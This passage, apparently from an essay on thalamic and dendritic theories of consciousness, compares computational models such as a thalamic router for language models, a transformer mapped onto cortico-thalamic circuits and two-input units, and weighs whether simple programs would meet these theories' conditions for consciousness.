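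The full model watched short films of 156 objects from 20 categories and learned only from its prediction errors. Its highest area grouped the objects into five classes by overall shape, such as round or boxy, as did 30 people who compared the same objects. Two comparison networks trained by backpropagation, the standard training method in AI, formed only weak groupings that stayed close to the raw images. One of these networks also had a pulvinar layer, so the pulvinar alone cannot explain the difference. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the difference to two-way connections between areas, competition among cells and a Hebbian element in the learning rule. They present the model as a theory of learning and discourage readers from judging it as a machine-learning method.

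The model adds a closed loop from cortex to pulvinar and back. Timing matters in the model, as it does in Llinás and Ribary's theory, but the model's rhythm keeps two signals apart so that the cortex can compare them, whereas theirs brings two signals together. The model's neurons sum all their inputs at a single point, so it has no apical coupling to gate. A later chapter on this approach, *Computational Contributions of the Thalamus to Learning and Memory* (2022), describes a thalamic gate, but the basal ganglia use it to regulate action.

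### A thalamus that withholds evidence

In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (2025), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that the thalamus prevents the same evidence from supporting several competing interpretations at once. Their example has a row of three pixels and three features that might have lit them. Feature *a* lights the first two pixels, *b* lights all three, and *c* lights the last two. If all three pixels are lit, each feature at first receives full support.

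But *b* alone would explain everything. If, for illustration, each feature has a 0.1 chance of being present, the chance of *b* alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while the chance of *a* and *c* without *b* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The circuit reaches the better explanation by passing signals back and forth. Layer 6 of each feature's column excites cells in the reticular nucleus, which reduce the evidence that relay cells pass to the competing columns. The column for *b* has the most support, so it gradually deprives the other two of evidence.

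Layer-5 cells combine input from below with feedback at their apical dendrites, then send the result to these relay cells as evidence. Dendritic integration theory also requires the thalamus to receive this combined result. But in that theory the thalamus controls whether context can affect a cell's response to evidence, whereas here context controls how much evidence gets through the thalamus.

Like people, the model fills in illusory edges, spreads an illusory colour up to them, and recognises a partly hidden object more easily than one with the same parts erased. These effects concern conscious experience, but George and colleagues offer the model as an account of visual inference. They derived the circuit from an earlier vision program, which performed the same inference through ordinary message passing between variables. The illusions are good evidence for that procedure but much weaker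 evidence that a thalamus carries it out.

### Transformers as cortico-thalamic circuits

In *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, Granier and Senn (2025) ask how the brain could do the same computation as a transformer, the design behind large language models. In self-attention, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each word, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, then mixes the values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query.

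In a made-up example using the phrase "river bank", the query for "bank" is (1, 2), the key for "river" is (1, 3) and the key for "bank" is (1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives scores of 7 for "river" and 3 for "bank". Dividing each score by their total gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The values measure association with water, and are 10 for "river" and 2 for "bank". The new value for "bank" is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, up from 2.

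In the proposed circuit, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 compare the query with the key. Core thalamic cells bring the query to their basal dendrites, and matrix cells bring the key to their apical dendrites. The result goes to the apical dendrites of thin-tufted layer-5 cells, which multiply it by the value arriving at their basal dendrites. Thick-tufted cells add up the products and drive a higher-order nucleus, which sums the contributions of several cortical areas.

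If this mapping is right, ordinary transformers already do some of what dendritic integration theory requires. They keep evidence and context separate and multiply one by the other, and the context is selective. Aru, Larkum and Shine claim that language models have no counterpart of the two-compartment cell, which would then be true of the models' parts but doubtful of their computation. But the mapping does not supply the rest of the theory. It puts the multiplication in thin-tufted cells, has no separate gate, and runs from one thalamic nucleus onward to another. Granier and Senn support this design by citing Cassidy and colleagues' finding that layer 5 avoids reciprocal loops. They did not test the design's performance, and they do not claim that the brain literally implements transformers or that the computation produces consciousness.

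### A language model with a thalamic router

In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, Khadangi (2026) built a working language model whose layers are treated as cortical columns. Each column sends a "layer-5" output to a thalamic router. The router combines an always-on local signal with a diffuse signal based on the average of everything earlier in the text. A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the diffuse signal, and its value depends partly on how far the current state is from that average. After a competition stage modelled on the reticular nucleus, the result adjusts the queries of the next column.

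This model comes closest to the missing gate. With the gate at 0, the diffuse context has no effect, but the columns still process the words. However, the signal goes forward to the next column, not back to the column that sent it.

The aim was to reduce forgetting. The model trained first on web pages, then on Wikipedia articles and finally on mathematics problems, with a separate memory module loosely based on the hippocampus. Khadangi removed the two additions in turn and measured cumulative forgetting, where lower is better:

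| | With the memory module | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the thalamic router | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Without it | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The router helped noticeably alongside the memory module but hardly at all without it. The router also worsened the final score on the Wikipedia articles. Even the complete model had a final perplexity of 990 on web pages, which is about equivalent to choosing evenly among 990 tokens at each step. Khadangi describes the biology as "architectural guidance rather than literal biological models" and argues for the design on engineering grounds.

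### Units with two inputs

Adeel and Bilal (2026), in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, modify the transformer with units based on layer-5 cells. In their simplest equation, a query Q changes under the influence of a key K:

new Q = Q + Q × K = Q × (1 + K)

This is the earlier formula for a gated cell, B × (1 + g × A), with the gate fixed open. A second equation imitates REM sleep, when apical input alone can make a cell fire. It replaces the first Q on the right-hand side with a contextual signal, so the unit can be active without evidence.

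On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a network with four layers of these units and two of ordinary attention scored 75.01 per cent. A normal transformer with more than twice as many parameters scored 74.80 per cent. Networks made only of the new layers scored 70.24 per cent or less. On an easier set of small images, one layer of the new units scored 75.2 per cent and one transformer layer scored 44.6 per cent, but with four layers each, both scored about 80 per cent. The units seem to make shallow networks learn faster, but they have not yet shown a clear advantage in accuracy at scale.

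The biological labels also fit loosely. The ImageNet networks used the equation based on REM sleep, with the picture entering as "context" and the "evidence" starting out as random numbers. Adeel and Bilal found that a single pass of interaction among the units did about as well as repeated rounds, and they reported all their results for a single pass.

Adeel and Bilal state that their "mental-state" modes do not imply subjective experience. *A Cellular Doctrine of Morality* (2026), which describes the same kind of neuron, less cautiously suggests that more cooperation between a cell's two inputs means a higher mental state. An equation with one multiplication would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

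On the computation reading, the five models compare as follows on the dendritic conditions that Monty does not clearly meet:

| Condition | Predicting pulvinar | Visual inference | Attention circuit | Thalamic router | Two-input units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met, in the waking equation |
| A gate | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met |
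| Control by a hub | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Output to the hub | Partly met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Return and broadcast | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Continued circulation | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

### The whole loop in a few lines

A very small program could contain all these parts. Suppose it has two units, "face" with evidence B = 6 and "vase" with B = 4. Each unit outputs B × (1 + g × A). A hub collects the outputs, holds the gate g at 1, and sends each unit a context signal A equal to twice that unit's share of the total output. Then the cycle repeats.

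The first round has no context, so the outputs are 6 and 4. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so A is 1.2 and 0.8, and the next outputs are 13.2 and 7.2. After several more rounds, they settle at about 14.2 and 6.5. If the hub sets g to 0, they fall back to 6 and 4. The program has evidence and context, amplification, a gate, a hub that receives the combined result, a return path and continuing circulation. Its context comes from very few sources, but a thousand units would need hardly any more code. More realistic cells also take little computation. *Two-compartment neuronal spiking model expressing brain-state specific apical-amplification, -isolation and -drive regimes* (2023) describes a neuron that can also isolate its apical input, as in deep sleep, and approximates the neuron with a simple function of a kind already common in AI.

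If the dendritic conditions are sufficient for consciousness and only the computation matters, then the two-unit program is conscious. Few people would call it conscious, but anyone who rejects that conclusion has to add a condition or give up one of the two assumptions. A similar question arises for Monty if its developers add such a gate and loop. Someone who thinks the change makes Monty no more likely to be conscious can't have been relying much on the missing gate as a reason to deny that Monty is conscious.

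Many other theories have the same difficulty. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls it the "small model objection" to global workspace theory, because about ten artificial neurons are enough to implement the theory's distinction between local and global processing. The paper argues that because theorists value simplicity, a good functional theory will usually describe something that a simple system can do. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a choice between accepting that very simple systems can be conscious and adding requirements that are often arbitrary.

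Some theorists accept that simple systems can be conscious. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) attributes a simple form of consciousness to small networks with the right functional organisation. Its conditions are stricter than the dendritic ones, and the two-unit program would not meet them, because the system must also learn, act on a world and receive rewards.

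### What a defender could add

Adding a minimum number of cells to the criteria for consciousness would be hard to justify. An anaesthetised brain has as many neurons as a waking one, and no thalamocortical theorist has said how many coupled cells are enough. A minimum could also exclude small animals, which was Ward and Guevara's objection to using field strength as the criterion.

Requiring living cells would exclude the program, but not every small system. The mouse brain slices that Llinás, Leznik and Urbano studied were alive and showed the coincidence effect at 40 Hz. If such a slice is not conscious, living cells and coincidence together are not enough for consciousness, and the theory still needs another condition.

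A defender could also adopt stricter rules for what counts as carrying out the computation, which are needed in any case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a proof that nearly every neural network that gives the right answers implements any given algorithm for the task, if there are no limits on how one translates between network and algorithm. Stricter rules would stop people from finding a thalamic gate wherever they look for one, but they would not exclude the two-unit program, in which one variable plainly is the gate and another the context.

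For Llinás and Ribary's theory, the best reply is that resonance happens in real time. A laptop can calculate the states of forty oscillators one after another without any physical oscillators being in step, so the wiring reading is the natural one for this theory. That reading excludes the laptop but not a cheap circuit board of real oscillators. The condition of variety does little to exclude the board, because even ten units that can each be in or out of step have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A defender would need to say how much variety is enough and show that this amount separates waking brains from seizures for a reason that also applies to circuit boards.

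Ward could defend the 2011 theory with the same reply. The 2022 version is easier to defend on this point, since a program produces no field of the right kind and is not alive. But the requirements for a physical field and a living system are then what exclude machines, and the thalamus only explains where consciousness occurs in animals like us. Ward and Guevara would still have to explain why a field with the same structure would not be enough in a machine.

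Apical amplification theory seems the most vulnerable to counterexamples, because it sets the fewest requirements for consciousness. Its defenders can reply that they are describing how a brain makes some contents conscious, not listing everything that consciousness requires. Bachmann and colleagues can defend dendritic integration theory in the same way, since an unconscious program that has the loop doesn't contradict the claim that consciousness requires it. But a theory defended this way can only provide evidence that a machine is not conscious, never that it is.

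A defender could make a more ambitious reply, based on the theory itself, by requiring the context to come from a rich model of the world instead of picking an arbitrary number of cells. Larkum describes apical input as a prediction from the rest of the brain, which the two-unit program lacks. Its "face" unit would work just as well under the label "teapot", because nothing in the program represents faces. Requiring a rich model would exclude this program but favour large AI systems, whose models are far richer. The defender would then have to take seriously a large language model with a thalamic gate and a return path, and Khadangi has already built a small one with the gate.
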